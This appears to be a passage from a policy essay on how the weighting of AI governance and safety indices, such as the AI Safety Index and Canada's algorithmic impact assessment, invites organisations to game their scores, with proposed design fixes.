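Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index to track models over time on one continuous scale. The OECD updates its index every year and warns readers to compare editions with care because the indicators and data change. If the OECD also published one year's results under both the old and new methods, readers could see how much the changes affect the results.

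### What the weights reward

A company or government that wants a higher score will look for improvements that are cheap and heavily weighted. In a weighted average, if an indicator has effective weight W and costs c to raise by one point, each unit of money spent on it adds W/c to the score. This return stays the same until the indicator reaches its maximum or further points become more expensive, so it can make sense to raise the indicator with the highest return to its maximum before starting on the next.

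Improving documents is often the cheapest way to raise a score. In the Global Index on Responsible AI, if the policy indicator has a weight of 4 per cent, a guideline adds 1.3 points to a country's total, while provisions for implementing the policy, such as a budget or a monitoring body, add 0.2. A government that cares only about its score would write guidelines on many subjects without funding them.

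A company can also raise its overall score in the AI Safety Index just by returning the institute's survey. If reviewers weigh the ten indicators in Information Sharing equally, going from an F to an A on the survey indicator adds 0.07 grade points overall, nearly seven times the published gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The institute has a good reason to reward the answers, which give reviewers evidence they can't get elsewhere, but it could use them as evidence for other indicators without giving credit for returning the survey.

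A department can also get a lower risk score by not knowing the answer to a question. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments that don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but on risk questions it can make a system look less risky than it is. The second benefits model got 4 points for using several data sources and 4 for connecting to other IT systems. A department that hadn't checked either would have reported 22 points instead of 30. Giving unknown risks the highest score would give departments a reason to find out.

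The all-or-nothing deduction also distorts departments' effort, because mitigation points can't change a system's level until the department earns its 62nd. The secretariat could instead deduct 15 per cent of the raw score multiplied by the share of mitigation points earned. For the system with 93 raw points, each additional mitigation point would then lower the score by about 0.2 points, however many the department already had.

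Some tests in the Intelligence Index already limit how much easy gains can raise a score. One gives no credit for a task if the model breaks a guardrail while completing it, and another gives zero to any code change that fails a blocking check, according to Artificial Analysis. A scorecard could likewise withhold credit for a safety policy until the company shows it has carried out the policy.

Keeping the weights secret would also make them harder to exploit, but nobody outside the publisher could then audit them. A publisher can instead keep the weights public and make the assessment harder to prepare for, by using private test questions or inspecting a few policies chosen after the companies have reported. Companies would still know which practices count, and following those practices would be the surest way to score well.
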